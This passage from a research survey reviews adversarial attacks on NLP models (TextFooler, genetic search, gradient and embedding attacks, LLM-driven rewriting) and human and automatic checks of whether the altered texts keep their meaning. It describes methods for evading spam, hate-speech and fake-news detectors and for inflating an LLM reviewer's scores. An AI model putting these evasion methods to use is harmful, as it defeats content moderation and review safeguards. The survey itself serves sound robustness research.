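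margin terms + λ₁ · Σ ‖δ_i‖₂ + λ₂ · Σ (distance from x_i + δ_i to the nearest word)

where x_i is the embedding of word i and δ_i is the change to it. After every step, the program also moves each vector to a real word, instead of waiting until the end.

The λ₁ term, known as group lasso, keeps the number of changed words small. Under the squared penalty that Carlini and Wagner used, moving one word by 2 gives a penalty of 4, and so does moving four words by 1 each. Under group lasso the penalties are 2 and 4, so the search tends to concentrate the change in one word. The λ₂ term penalizes points that are far from any word.

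On news texts averaging 30 words, the attack changed 2.17 words on average and succeeded 86% of the time. On translation, with sentences averaging 11.5 words, it changed 3.5 words on average and succeeded 89.4% of the time. These budgets are similar in word count, but they amount to about 7% of the average news text and 30% of the average sentence to be translated.

Many of the generated examples are invalid. "A child is splashing in the water" became "A children is unionists in the water", which is not valid English. Translation also lacks a class that can stay the same while the words change, because a correct translation has to follow its source. A second version of the attack altered a report on food shortages in North Korea to make its summary include "police arrest". The altered report began "north detectives is apprehended its fourth winter", and the model summarised it as "north police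 arrest fourth winter of food shortages". This summary is nonsense, but it fairly reflects the altered text, which is also nonsense.

In *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021) choose words only after the search is over. During the search, they give every item in the vocabulary a probability at each position in the text, and the network receives the average of the embeddings, weighted by those probabilities. A position that is 60% "good" and 40% "bad" in the soup example has the embedding (0.76, 0.84). The search adjusts unrestricted numbers, which the softmax function turns into probabilities that add up to 1, just as tanh turns unrestricted numbers into valid pixel values. Random noise during the search keeps most positions close to a single word. At the end, the program draws up to 100 texts from the probabilities, stopping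 when one fools the model.

The objective has three parts:

margin term + λ_lm · (improbability of the text) + λ_sim · (1 − BERTScore)

The second part penalises word sequences to which a language model assigns low probability. The third uses BERTScore, which pairs each word of the original with the most similar word in the altered text, using embeddings that depend on the surrounding words. Guo and colleagues ran the attack on a version of BERT, a widely used language model, trained to classify news, and its accuracy fell from 95.1% to 2.5%.

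Without the fluency term, a report about Turkey's talks with the European Union was headed "Turkey a step closer to Uber" and contained the non-word "accessrage". Adding the term produced real words, but the talks were now with Barcelona. The story arguably still belonged under world news, its original category, even though its facts had changed.

In another task, the model decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. In one example, the first sentence gave limits for pesticides in water, and the second claimed that "no assigned value" existed. The attack replaced "no" with "varying", which changed the model's answer from contradiction to entailment. Guo and colleagues list this as a success, but the edited sentences no longer contradict each other, and the model's new answer seems better than its old one.

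Guo and colleagues also describe a hard limit, under which the dissimilarity between the texts must not exceed ε, but they use penalties instead. Penalties discourage large changes without ruling any out. They also fixed the penalty weights in advance using held-out data, whereas the Carlini-Wagner attack finds a separate c for every input. A per-sample budget would again have to be a test on the finished text. Guo and colleagues mention that the texts could be filtered this way, but they checked only whether the model misclassified them.

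### Training on vectors that never become words

Someone who wants to train a model, rather than to deceive one already in use, can skip the return to words. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, add the perturbation to the embeddings and leave it there. They place the embeddings of a text end to end as one long vector, calculate the gradient g of the loss, and use

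r = ε · g / ‖g‖₂

The L2 counterpart of FGSM steps along the gradient itself rather than only its signs, because this is the most harmful step for a linear model under an L2 limit. *Revisiting LSTM Networks for Semi-Supervised Text Classification via Mixed Objective Function* (2020) trains with this perturbation.

Miyato and colleagues also used virtual adversarial training, which works on unlabeled text. They searched for the perturbation that most changed the model's own prediction, then trained the model to keep that prediction stable. They aimed to classify ordinary text better, so the training examples did not need to be readable.

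A vector that falls between word embeddings corresponds to no actual text, so it is not a valid adversarial example. Ebrahimi and colleagues call such vectors pseudo-adversarial examples. They found that training on real character changes made a model more resistant to such changes than training on these vectors did.

FreeLB, a method from 2019, takes several PGD steps on the embeddings instead of one. It updates the model using the gradients from all the steps, so the perturbed embeddings from the intermediate steps also serve as training examples. It still limits the perturbation by a single L2 norm over the whole text.

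Such a limit treats texts of different lengths differently. If all n words of a text move by the same distance s, the total L2 length is s · √n, so a budget of ε allows each word to move by ε/√n. With ε = 5:

| Words in the text | Change per word, spread evenly | Budget needed for 0.25 per word |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.25 | 5 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 25 | 1.0 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

In the soup example, a change of 0.25 can move "good" closer to "nice", which has the same label, but cannot move it closer to "bad" than to its original embedding. A change of 1.0 can move it past "bad", which is 0.72 away. A shared budget therefore allows only small word changes in a long review but large ones in a short review. Short texts should get the smaller changes, because a single word is more likely to decide their label.

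The perturbation can also be spread unevenly, because the gradient is usually larger for some words than for others and an L2 limit allows nearly the whole budget of 5 to go to one word. Setting ε_i = s · √n corrects for length on average, but it does not limit how much of the budget goes to the most important word.

Token-aware virtual adversarial training controls the perturbation separately for each token (a word or piece of a word), so words in the same text can have different budgets. This gives finer control than a per-sample budget. The method also stores a perturbation for every token in the vocabulary and starts from it whenever the token occurs again. However, its adjustments come from gradients, so they reflect what is difficult for the model rather than how far a word can be perturbed before its meaning changes.

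The effect of all these budgets also depends on the scale of the embeddings. If training doubles the length of every embedding, a perturbation of length 5 becomes half as large relative to them. Training could therefore make a network look robust by enlarging its embeddings, unless the training program holds their scale fixed.

Sato and colleagues (2018) made the perturbations easier to interpret. They build each one from directions that lead from the current word to other real words:

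r_i = Σ α_k · (e_k − e_i) / ‖e_k − e_i‖₂

Here e_i is the embedding of the current word, e_k is that of another word, and the gradient determines the weights α_k. The perturbation points mainly towards the word with the largest weight. The result is still a vector that doesn't correspond to a sentence, but a reader can inspect its direction. In the soup example, a reader could see that the program had moved "good" towards "bad", and could object. A program could also leave out directions towards known antonyms before training.

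### Lists of permitted words

Another family of attacks moves only between real words and needs no gradient. TextFooler, from 2020, is a greedy search, which means that it takes the best available step each time and doesn't go back:

1. Delete each word in turn and record how much the probability of the correct class falls. Words that cause a large fall come first.
2. For the first word, list other words with a high cosine similarity and the same part of speech.
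3. Discard any candidate that would make the whole text too dissimilar to the original, according to a model that encodes each text as one vector.
4. If a remaining candidate changes the model's answer, stop. Otherwise keep the one that most reduces the probability of the correct class, and go to the next word.

Step 2 uses counter-fitted word embeddings, in which synonyms have been moved closer together and antonyms further apart. Without counter-fitting, "cheaper" would be a leading candidate to replace "expensive".

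Replacing words in a fixed order can miss a smaller change. Yang and colleagues note that replacing the three most important words may fail even though replacing only the first and third would work. The genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues (2018) explores more combinations because it keeps several partial solutions, while the greedy search keeps one. It begins with many copies of the text, each with a different word replaced, and scores them by how close they bring the model to the wrong answer. It then combines high-scoring copies, taking some words from each, replaces another word in the result, and repeats.

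The budget in both attacks is a list of allowed words and a similarity threshold. The list already varies from word to word, since a common adjective has many neighbours and a technical term may have none. How well the substitutions preserve meaning depends on the source of the list. A language model filling the blank in "the food was ___" may give "good" and "bad" similar probabilities. A thesaurus avoids this problem, but replacing words one at a time can still break up a phrase. Yang and colleagues give the example of "New York" becoming "Fresh York", and their own attack can replace two-word phrases as units.

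Their attack can also replace a name with another of the same type, chosen from names that do not occur in the training texts of the correct class. This is risky when the task is to identify a topic. In a business story, the attack could replace a bank's name with that of an organisation that appears only in sports reports, and the story might then really be about sport.

The same whole-text similarity threshold usually allows more word changes in a long text than in a short one, because each replaced word tends to have less influence on the encoding of a long text. The comparison by Guo and colleagues is consistent with this. After TextFooler's changes, the average cosine similarity to the original was 0.86 for IMDB film reviews but only 0.57 for AG News items, which are much shorter. The tasks differ in other ways too, so length may not explain the whole gap.

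### Rewriting by a language model

In *From Insight to Exploit* (2025), Sultana, Rashid and colleagues used language models for the whole rewriting task. The targets were also language models, used to detect spam, hate speech, toxic comments and false news claims. In the more elaborate version of the attack, one model explains why the target classified the text correctly, a second turns the explanation into instructions, and a third rewrites the text. A fourth scores the new text's similarity to the original. If the target still classifies the text correctly or the similarity score is too low, the process repeats with feedback, for up to eight rounds.

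With GPT-4o as both attacker and target, the attack success rate ranged from 47.36% on one spam dataset to 96.81% on hate speech. An earlier method that relied on typos, synonyms and unguided paraphrases never exceeded 1.15% on the same model. The attack uses no gradient and can change the words completely, so edit counts and distances between word embeddings are weak evidence of whether a rewrite is valid.

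The only budget is a minimum similarity score, set at 7 for GPT-4o and 6 for Llama-3-70B. Sultana and colleagues checked outputs by hand and found that Llama judged similarity poorly, often giving high scores to short fragments of the original message produced by a simpler version of their attack. With Llama, this simpler version beat the elaborate one on both spam datasets, by 73.96% to 63.54% on one of them. Some of that lead may be spurious, since a fragment of a spam message without its offer or link may no longer be spam.

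A separate minimum similarity score for each text would be easy to program but would have little effect with a judge like Llama. Llama gave dissimilar texts 1 or 2 and similar ones 6 or more, with no scores in between, so a minimum of 3 would accept the same rewrites as a minimum of 6.

### What a radius can control

A per-sample radius ε_i fits some of these attacks better than others:

| Attack | What limits the change | Possible use of ε_i |
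|---|---|---|
| Embedding noise (Miyato and colleagues, FreeLB) | L2 length over the whole text | Replaces ε directly |
| Token-aware training | A limit for each token | Sets the total, which the tokens then share |
| Carlini-Wagner | Nothing; it seeks the smallest change | Accepts or rejects the result |
| Papernot and colleagues | Nothing; it stops when the answer changes | Accepts or rejects the result |
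| HotFlip, synonym substitution | Number of edits, word lists, similarity thresholds | Limits how far away a replacement word may lie |
| Seq2Sick, Guo and colleagues | Penalties | Accepts or rejects the result |
| Rewriting by a language model | A similarity score | None, unless a text encoder supplies a distance |

Even where ε_i fits the attack, computing it with adaptive neighbourhoods or the half-distance rule requires the distance between inputs. A text of 25 words and a text of 400 have different numbers of embeddings, so the L2 distance between the two lists is undefined. Padding the shorter text would make the distance depend mostly on length and word order.

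Averaging the word embeddings gives every text a vector of the same size, which makes the radii easy to calculate. But if one word in a text of n words moves by a distance d, the average moves by only d/n. A radius of 0.1 lets a single word move by 2.5 in a 25-word text and by 40 in a 400-word text. In the soup example, a move of 0.72 turns "good" into "bad", so the radius would give almost no protection against replacing the one word that decides the label.

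A model that encodes whole texts can account for word order and context, so it may detect a reversed meaning that the average would miss. But a radius computed from its vectors limits distance in the encoder's space, while the attack changes words. The program would have to encode each altered text and check its distance from the original, so the radius would again serve as an acceptance test.

Dia, Barshan and Babanezhad (2019), in *Semantics Preserving Adversarial Attacks*, object to searching within a sphere, since the best region may have another shape. They train a network to compress inputs into a smaller space that is meant to capture their meaning, change the compressed input, and convert the result back into an image or a text. Changes made in that space should follow the ways real inputs vary. They still set a fixed limit on the distance between the original and the converted result,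 so their method changes the direction of the search but applies the same budget to every input.

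## What human readers say about altered texts

Attacks on text use word lists and similarity thresholds instead of human readers to check whether the altered text keeps its meaning. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) showed human readers the results of two such attacks, TextFooler and the genetic attack. Both attacks had high reported success rates, and their inventors had claimed that the altered texts kept their meaning.

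Morris and colleagues sorted the constraints on an altered text into four groups, which they illustrated with a line from Shakespeare, "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?":

- Semantics: the meaning must stay the same. Changing "summer's" to "winter's" breaks this constraint.
- Grammaticality: the change must not add errors, such as "Shall I compares thee".
- Overlap: the two texts must share most of their characters, which rules out heavy misspelling.
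- Non-suspicion: readers must not suspect that anyone has altered the text. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning, but Shakespeare never wrote "gonna".

To test whether the changes preserved meaning, they drew 100 successful examples for each combination of attack and dataset. They collected ten ratings of each example on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Workers saw the original and altered texts side by side, with the differences highlighted, and rated the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

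Morris and colleagues proposed an average rating of 4 ("agree") as the pass mark. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70. The two scores are hard to compare because TextFooler was run against BERT, while the genetic attack was run against an older type of network. Readers also often disagreed, with only about five of the ten choosing the most common answer on average.

One review called a film "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride". TextFooler turned this into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and BERT's classification changed from positive to negative. This counted as a successful attack, but few readers would take the new wording as praise, so the negative classification may well be correct.

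The workers also guessed which film reviews in a shuffled mix were real and which were altered. They judged 57% of TextFooler's texts to be computer-altered, compared with 19% of the originals.

### Fitting the thresholds to readers

Morris and colleagues then used readers to choose stricter thresholds. They showed workers pairs of words and asked whether replacing one with the other generally preserves the meaning of a sentence. They used the answers to set the minimum cosine similarity between two words' vectors at 0.9, up from 0.5 in TextFooler. For vectors of length 1, this reduces the maximum L2 distance from 1.0 to about 0.45.

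Next, they generated examples at five thresholds for whole-passage similarity, from 0.95 to 0.99, and had workers rate 100 examples at each. They chose 0.98, where the workers on average agreed that the meaning was preserved. They also added a grammar checker and reran TextFooler's search under the new limits.

| Dataset | Meaning, original limits | Meaning, fitted limits | Attack success, original limits | Attack success, fitted limits |
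|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp business reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Single-sentence film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI sentence pairs | not rated | not rated | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI sentence pairs | not rated | not rated | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The attack success rate fell from over 80% to under 20% on every dataset, and the ratings rose to about the pass mark, although Yelp's stayed just below it. The word threshold caused most of the drop in success rate. When Morris and colleagues removed only that threshold, the rate rose to between 53% and 87%.

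Some of the lost examples may have kept their meaning, because one threshold for all words, like one ε for all inputs, can be too strict for some and too loose for others. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, later found that readers accept some substitutions that a similarity limit of 0.9 rejects. And because 4.06 is an average, some examples that pass the fitted limits must still fail with readers.

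The experiment also shows that an attack can appear stronger because its budget is larger. The TextFooler paper had reported a higher success rate than the genetic attack's, but that lead came from TextFooler's looser limits. Under equal limits, the genetic attack succeeded slightly more often (95.0% versus 91.1% under the loose limits and 12.0% versus 10.6% under the strict ones), though it needed more than 40 times as many queries to the model.

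Finally, Morris and colleagues trained BERT on both kinds of example. From 9,595 film-review sentences, the loose attack produced 7,382 examples and the strict attack produced 825. They added each set separately to the original training data and averaged the results of five runs. Test accuracy fell slightly with the loose examples and rose slightly with the strict ones. Neither set significantly changed the models' robustness when the researchers attacked them again.

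This is weak evidence that invalid examples do harm, because the loose set was also nine times as large. Training on a random sample of 825 loose examples would have shown whether their quality or their number lowered the accuracy. The null result on robustness also contradicts the original TextFooler paper, which reported an improvement. Morris and colleagues saw large differences between runs and suggest that the earlier result may have come from training only one model on each dataset.

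### From single words to whole texts

Hauser and colleagues extended the test to four attacks on BERT, using news stories and Yelp reviews. The attacks were TextFooler; PWWS, which takes synonyms from the dictionary database WordNet; and BERT-Attack and BAE, which use a language model to generate replacements. Workers judged one replaced word at a time, either on its own or highlighted in an 11-word fragment. For each attack, they rated 100 replacements shown alone and 100 shown in fragments, with ten workers per replacement. For fragments, they rated the statement "the change preserves the meaning of the text fragment". The scale ran from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree) in both cases.

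In a trial run, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning, apparently because they had judged whether both words fit the sentence. Hauser and colleagues added an explanation with an example, and hid test pairs such as "sofa" and "couch" among the isolated words to catch careless answers.

| Attack | Average rating in context (1 to 7) | Replacements rated above 5 | Estimated share of valid texts |
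|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.47 | 24% | about 4% |
| PWWS | 2.70 | 13% | slightly under 4% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.55 | 7% | under 2% |
| BAE | 1.85 | 3% | about 1% |

The last column is the source of the paper's headline claim that 96% to 99% of the examples do not preserve meaning. No worker rated a whole text. Hauser and colleagues called a replacement valid if its average rating reached 5, "somewhat agree", and a text valid if all its replacements were. They then calculated

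P(valid text) ≈ Σ p(i) · qⁱ

where p(i) is the share of successful examples with i replaced words and q is the share of valid replacements. With q = 0.24, a text with one replaced word has a 24% chance of being valid, one with two has 5.8%, and one with three has 1.4%. Most texts have at least three. When Hauser and colleagues ran TextFooler on their training data, only 11% of the altered news stories and 26% of the altered reviews differed from the original by one or two words.

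The formula assumes that the replacements in a text are independent. Hauser and colleagues admit that they aren't, but argue that the estimate is probably too high, since a reader who meets several doubtful words is less likely to accept the whole text. That is plausible, but dependence could also make the estimate too low, because some texts may be full of words with good synonyms while others have none. If every text had either only valid replacements or only invalid ones, and all texts had the same number of replacements, 24% of TextFooler's texts would be valid instead of 4%. The true share could lie anywhere between these figures, or below 4%, but even 24% would be a poor result for an attack meant to preserve meaning.

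TextFooler succeeded partly because its program measured each new version's similarity to the previous version instead of the original, so a text could change a lot through small steps. PGD's projection step prevents this. When Hauser and colleagues measured similarity to the original, TextFooler's success rate fell from 84.99% to 24.95% on news and from 90.47% to 49.22% on Yelp.

They also built a defence, based on the theory that the attacks work by giving the model strange words. During training, they select the words with the most influence on the loss, up to 40% of each text, and replace each with a random neighbour whose cosine similarity to it is above 0.5. The model trains on both the altered texts and the originals. In use, the defence makes eight randomly altered versions of each new text and adds up the model's scores for them.

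On news, the training step cut TextFooler's success rate from 84.99% to 52.37%, and the voting step cut it to 3.93%. On Yelp the figures were 90.47%, 29.79% and 4.37%. Clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. The attacks did not face the voting step during their search, but a real attacker would, so the final figures may be too low. A return to the original label also counts as a repair, which is wrong if the attack has changed what the text says. Hauser and colleagues concede that a text with 40% of its words replaced at random may not be a valid input either.

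For comparison, training on more than 100,000 TextFooler examples for each dataset reduced TextFooler's success rate on news to 56.20%. On Yelp, the rate was 95.12%, slightly higher than before.

### Does the reader still see the same class?

Neither of these studies asked readers to classify the altered text. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, asked 378 participants to do so. They noted that the attacks' developers had used few people in their own checks: two for TextFooler, three each for BERT-Attack and BAE, and twenty for the genetic attack.

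The nine attacks all replaced words in film and business reviews of at most 50 words. Each participant first saw five altered texts and five unrelated originals in random order, without knowing which were which, and labelled each as positive or negative. They also rated how clear each text was and guessed whether a computer had altered it. Later they compared four altered texts with their originals and judged whether the meaning was preserved, answering "no", "somehow", "almost" or "yes", scored from 1 to 4.

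| Attack | Original label chosen | Taken for computer-altered | Clarity (1 to 4) | Meaning preserved (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 2.64 | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 2.88 | 1.70 |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% | 2.34 | 1.99 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.40 | 2.07 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.26 | 2.09 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 3.06 | 2.67 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.72 | 2.47 |
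| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.71 | 2.09 |
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.70 | 2.58 |
| All altered texts | 71.86% | 60.33% | 2.60 | 2.11 |
| Originals | 88.78% | 21.43% | 3.44 | – |

Readers disagreed with the original label on 28% of the altered texts and 11% of the unaltered ones, so the attacks don't account for all of the disagreement. The overall difference is about 17 percentage points. For TextFooler, FGA (a faster version of the genetic attack), IGA and Kuleshov, the difference was not statistically significant. For BAE and CLARE, readers chose the original label little more often than they would have by chance.

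A result near 50% may mean that half the texts acquired the opposite sentiment, or that many lost any clear sentiment and readers guessed. Readers could answer only "positive" or "negative", so their answers can't distinguish between these cases. BAE and CLARE scored above average for clarity, so at least some of their texts probably make sense and express the opposite opinion.

Dyrmishi and colleagues use "validity" to refer only to the label. Readers' ratings for clarity and suspicion give some idea of whether the texts could also occur in practice, and many altered texts do badly on both. Readers thought 87% of the altered texts they found "not clear" were computer-altered, compared with 26% of those they found "very clear".

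Readers also reported new grammatical errors in 40.6% of the altered texts, while an automatic checker found errors in only 17.7%. Morris and colleagues used the same checker to certify that their strict examples contained no new errors, so those examples may contain some that it missed.

The share of words changed ranged up to 40%. Texts with more changed words seemed more suspicious and less clear to readers, and kept less of their meaning. But the share of changed words had no significant linear correlation with whether readers chose the original label. This result combines all nine attacks, and the relation might differ within a single attack. Still, it would make sense if a single word, such as "good" in the soup example, often decides the label. A limit on the number of edits, even one chosen separately for each text, therefore protects the label poorly unless it also accounts for which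 words change.

### One attack, four different scores

All three studies tested TextFooler, with these results:

| Study | What readers saw | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Whole passages, side by side | Whether the changes preserve the meaning | 3.28 of 5 |
| Hauser and colleagues | One change in an 11-word fragment | Whether the change preserves the meaning | 3.47 of 7 |
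| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Whole texts, side by side | Whether the altered text preserves the meaning | 2.47 of 4 |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | The altered text alone | Whether it is positive or negative | 85.9% original label |

Converting the ratings to a common scale, with the lowest answer at 0 and the highest at 100, equates answers that mean different things. TextFooler would score 57, 41 and 49 after this conversion. But the middle of the five-point scale is "not sure", while the middle of the four-point scale lies between "somehow" and "almost". Hauser and colleagues also showed one change at a time, while the others asked about the combined effect of all changes.

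Readers' ranking of the attacks also varies between studies. Morris and colleagues' readers rated TextFooler above the genetic attack, while Dyrmishi and colleagues' readers rated it below FGA, a different version of the genetic attack. The studies also attacked different models and used texts of different lengths, and FGA could change at most 20% of the words. Any of these factors could explain the reversal.

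Small differences in how the question is worded also affect readers' ratings. Mechanical Turk offers a ready-made questionnaire that asks how similar two sentences are, but Morris and colleagues advise against it because people tend to call two sentences similar when they share most of their words, even if the meanings differ. Studies that ask about similarity will therefore tend to report better results for attacks that change few words.

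Preserving the meaning is also different from preserving the label. Morris and colleagues give the example of a program that classifies passages as Modern or Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" can change the correct label, but a reader asked about meaning would approve the substitution because the meaning stays the same.

More often, the meaning changes but the label doesn't. One of TextFooler's edits changed a "mildly entertaining" 77 minutes to a "marginally comical" one, which is a different claim about the film but arguably the same faint praise. Texts from the Kuleshov attack and from PWWS both scored 2.09 for preserved meaning, but readers gave the Kuleshov texts their original label 86.8% of the time, compared with 74.8% for PWWS.

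The estimate that about 4% of TextFooler's examples are valid is therefore compatible with readers giving 85.9% of them the original label. For adversarial training, the label matters more than the meaning, since a sentence can change its meaning and still be a correctly labelled example. By that measure, TextFooler does fairly well on short reviews. But most of its examples are poor training data because they contain wording that people rarely use, such as "clever smithereens" in one altered review.

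### When readers don't mind

Some attackers do not need perfect grammar or a faithful paraphrase. A spammer, for example, wants the message to get past the filter and still sell the product. If a rewrite advertises the same product with different claims, the meaning has changed, but "spam" is still the correct label.

Some readers even tolerate visible edits. Morris and colleagues mention people who download pirated PDFs, who know that someone has altered the file to get it past a filter and don't care as long as they can read it. Attacks that misspell words also need tolerant readers, who have to correct the spelling themselves. A test that penalizes suspicious texts would reject these attacks even though they would work.

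Dyrmishi and colleagues accept that the right criteria depend on the attacker's aim, but point out that many attacks have to convince someone. Hate speech that nobody recognises as hateful has lost its effect, and a phishing email in odd English will put off some of its targets. In one of their examples, a detector missed a fake news story after an attack changed the names in it to "Slut Tower" and "Donald Hobo", but hardly anyone would believe the altered story.

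Readers' tolerance of altered text makes an attack practical, but it helps little in training, where the original label must still be correct.

### Readers' verdicts in 2026

The attacks in these three studies mostly date from 2018 to 2021. Newer results for word substitution on short texts look much the same. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, asked ten volunteers to label the sentiment of film reviews altered by five attacks, with 50 texts per attack and dataset. On single-sentence reviews, the volunteers chose the original label for 62.8% to 70.4% of the texts, depending on the attack. On IMDB reviews, which average about 215 words, they did so for 86.9% to 90.6% of the texts under four of the attacks and 64.4% under the fifth.

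The volunteers apparently did not label the original texts, so some disagreements may not be due to the attacks. The paper concludes that its attack, which ranked first on both datasets, preserves "the original semantics", but the Kuleshov results show that labels can't establish whether meaning is preserved.

Language models that rewrite whole passages seem to keep the meaning better. In *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Kaneko (2026) used them to reword the abstracts of scientific papers until another language model, acting as a reviewer, gave the papers higher scores. The program discarded versions that an automatic measure found too different from the original. Three doctoral students then compared 64 reworded abstracts with the originals, scoring each 0 if the meaning was completely different, 1 if it was partly different and 2 if it was exactly the same.

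The attack's ratings averaged 1.7 to 1.8, depending on the student, about the same as ordinary paraphrasing (1.5 to 1.8). An attack without a constraint on meaning averaged 0.5 to 0.7. Even so, an average of 1.7 implies that the student found some change of meaning in roughly 15% to 30% of the abstracts.

Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, compared rewrites of short personal stories, some true and some invented, by the language model Llama 3.3 and by people. The rewrites were meant to make a lie detector misjudge the stories without changing their content. A separate group of 349 readers gave 3,490 ratings from 1 to 5. The originals averaged 3.56, Llama's versions 3.66 and the human versions 3.15. The difference between Llama's versions and the originals was not statistically significant.

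This reverses an earlier result. According to Pfründer and colleagues, Mozes and colleagues (2021) found that people who replaced single words by hand produced valid examples more often than automated attacks did. The language model did better than people at rewriting whole texts.

But the readers answered an easier question than those of 2020 to 2023. They judged whether each text "follows realistically from the summary", using a three-sentence summary of the original, and never saw the original beside the rewrite. A rewrite can therefore change any detail that the summary leaves out and still score well. In one story, a woman picks up her niece at nine and they decide to forget their diets over breakfast. Llama's version leaves out both the hour and the diets. Before the rating, the researchers also removed 52 of Llama's 330 attempts because at least one version was much too short, and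 those attempts may have lost the most content.

The failure rates are not directly comparable with the older ones. Readers in 2026 have accepted most rewrites by language models, but still disagree with the original label on roughly a third of short reviews altered by word substitution. Neither Kaneko nor Pfründer and colleagues asked readers to assign a class to the rewritten text. Readers of the personal stories couldn't have assigned one anyway, because whether a story is true depends on what happened to its author.

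The instructions in *Hallucination-R1* (2026) come closer to testing whether an altered text keeps its label. At least three graduate students compared each of 500 paraphrased questions with its original. They were to accept a paraphrase only if it preserved the key entities, relations and conditions, and whatever determines the answer. Under that rule, a reader would reject "wherefore" if the task were to date the passage, but could accept it in almost any other task.

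## Automatic checks of meaning and how far they agree with people

An attack may try thousands of versions of a text, so programs do most of the checking. A program can test the arithmetic in a loan record exactly, but no exact test exists for whether two texts mean the same thing. Programs therefore use measures related to meaning, such as the distance between word or sentence vectors, the number of grammatical errors, how predictable the wording is, or a language model's assessment.

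### Word vectors

TextFooler compares words using counter-fitted vectors, a method from *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (2016). Counter-fitting starts with ordinary word vectors and lists of synonym and antonym pairs. It then moves the vectors to reduce the sum of three penalties, which apply when antonyms are close together, when synonyms are far apart, and when words move away from their original neighbours. The last penalty preserves what the original vectors captured about words on neither list. This takes less than two minutes on a laptop.

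Opposites missing from the lists can stay close together. Counter-fitting also adjusts each pair without accounting for where the two words end up relative to all the others. Attract-Repel, a successor from *Semantic Specialisation of Distributional Word Vector Spaces using Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Constraints* (2017), takes some of those other words into account.

Neither method separates the senses of a word, because each word has only one vector. For example, "ride" can mean a vehicle or an experience, which probably explains why TextFooler produced the phrase "surprisingly sappy motorbike" to describe a film.

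### Why sentence encoders can rate opposites as close

A sentence encoder, which gives a whole text one vector, can in principle use context to tell the senses of a word apart. TextFooler uses the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE) for its whole-text similarity check. Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022), in *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, compared USE with their own encoder, the Semantics-Preserving Encoder (SPE), on two changes to the sentence "This movie is so good":

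| Replacement for "good" | Similarity, USE | Similarity, SPE |
|---|---|---|
| "bad" | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| "tasty" | 0.89 | 0.95 |

USE gives "bad" a higher score than "tasty", so any threshold that rejects "bad" also rejects "tasty". Neither a stricter threshold nor a separate threshold for each text would solve this problem.

Herel and colleagues attribute the error to how such encoders learn. BERT learns to fill in missing words, and USE learns partly by predicting a sentence from the sentences around it. Reviewers use "good" and "bad" in the same contexts, so this kind of training gives the two words similar vectors, just as GloVe gives similar vectors to "expensive" and "cheaper".

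Replacing a single word also tends to lower the similarity less in a longer text. Suppose an encoder averaged word vectors that all had the same length and were at right angles to one another. Replacing one of n words would then leave a similarity of (n − 1)/n, which is 0.80 for five words and 0.95 for twenty. A threshold of 0.85 would accept any single replacement in a text of seven or more words, however different the new word was.

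*Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) found the same weakness in a systematic test. Replacing words with antonyms lowered the similarity score about as much as replacing them with synonyms, and synonyms for the wrong sense of a word scored as high as synonyms for the right one. The thresholds that attacks often use, about 0.85 or lower, did not filter out the invalid replacements.

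Encoders can also miss changed facts. In *Adversarial Gain*, Henderson, Sinha and colleagues (2018) used the InferSent encoder to measure the distance between each text and its attacked version. In a news sentence about the Palestinian prime minister, the attack changed his "hamas-led" government to a "gaza-israel" one, and the measured distance was 0.00. They also point out that a sentence on the border between two sentiments can rightly change class after a small edit. Even an accurate measure of meaning would therefore need a stricter limit for some texts than for others.

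### Counting only the successes that keep their meaning

SPE learns from labels instead of context. It averages the sentence vectors of seven small classifiers, trained on tasks such as judging sentiment, recognising emotions and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A sentiment classifier has to separate "good" from "bad", so it places the vectors for the two words far apart. Herel and colleagues trained more than 40 classifiers and chose the seven that together worked best on 400 altered sentences that people had rated.

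To test the encoder, they introduced the real attack success rate, or rASR:

rASR = attack success rate × share of the successful texts that people judge similar in meaning to the original

Five annotators rated pairs of texts from 1 to 4, and a pair counted as similar if the average was at least 2.5. These are the results for TextFooler with each encoder, with 100 rated pairs behind every rASR:

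| Dataset | Attack success, USE | rASR, USE | Attack success, SPE | rASR, SPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets | 75.4% | 20.4% | 68.3% | 30.7% |
| Hate speech tweets | 69.1% | 27.0% | 65.6% | 45.9% |
| Film-review sentences | 96.4% | 41.5% | 89.0% | 61.4% |
| Yelp reviews | 90.5% | 7.2% | 87.4% | 36.7% |

SPE lowered the attack success rate by only three to seven percentage points, so its higher rASR comes from accepting better texts, not from accepting far fewer. Herel and colleagues conclude that up to 70% of the examples from existing attacks should be discarded. Their Yelp figures are worse, with people accepting only 8 of the 100 texts that had passed USE.

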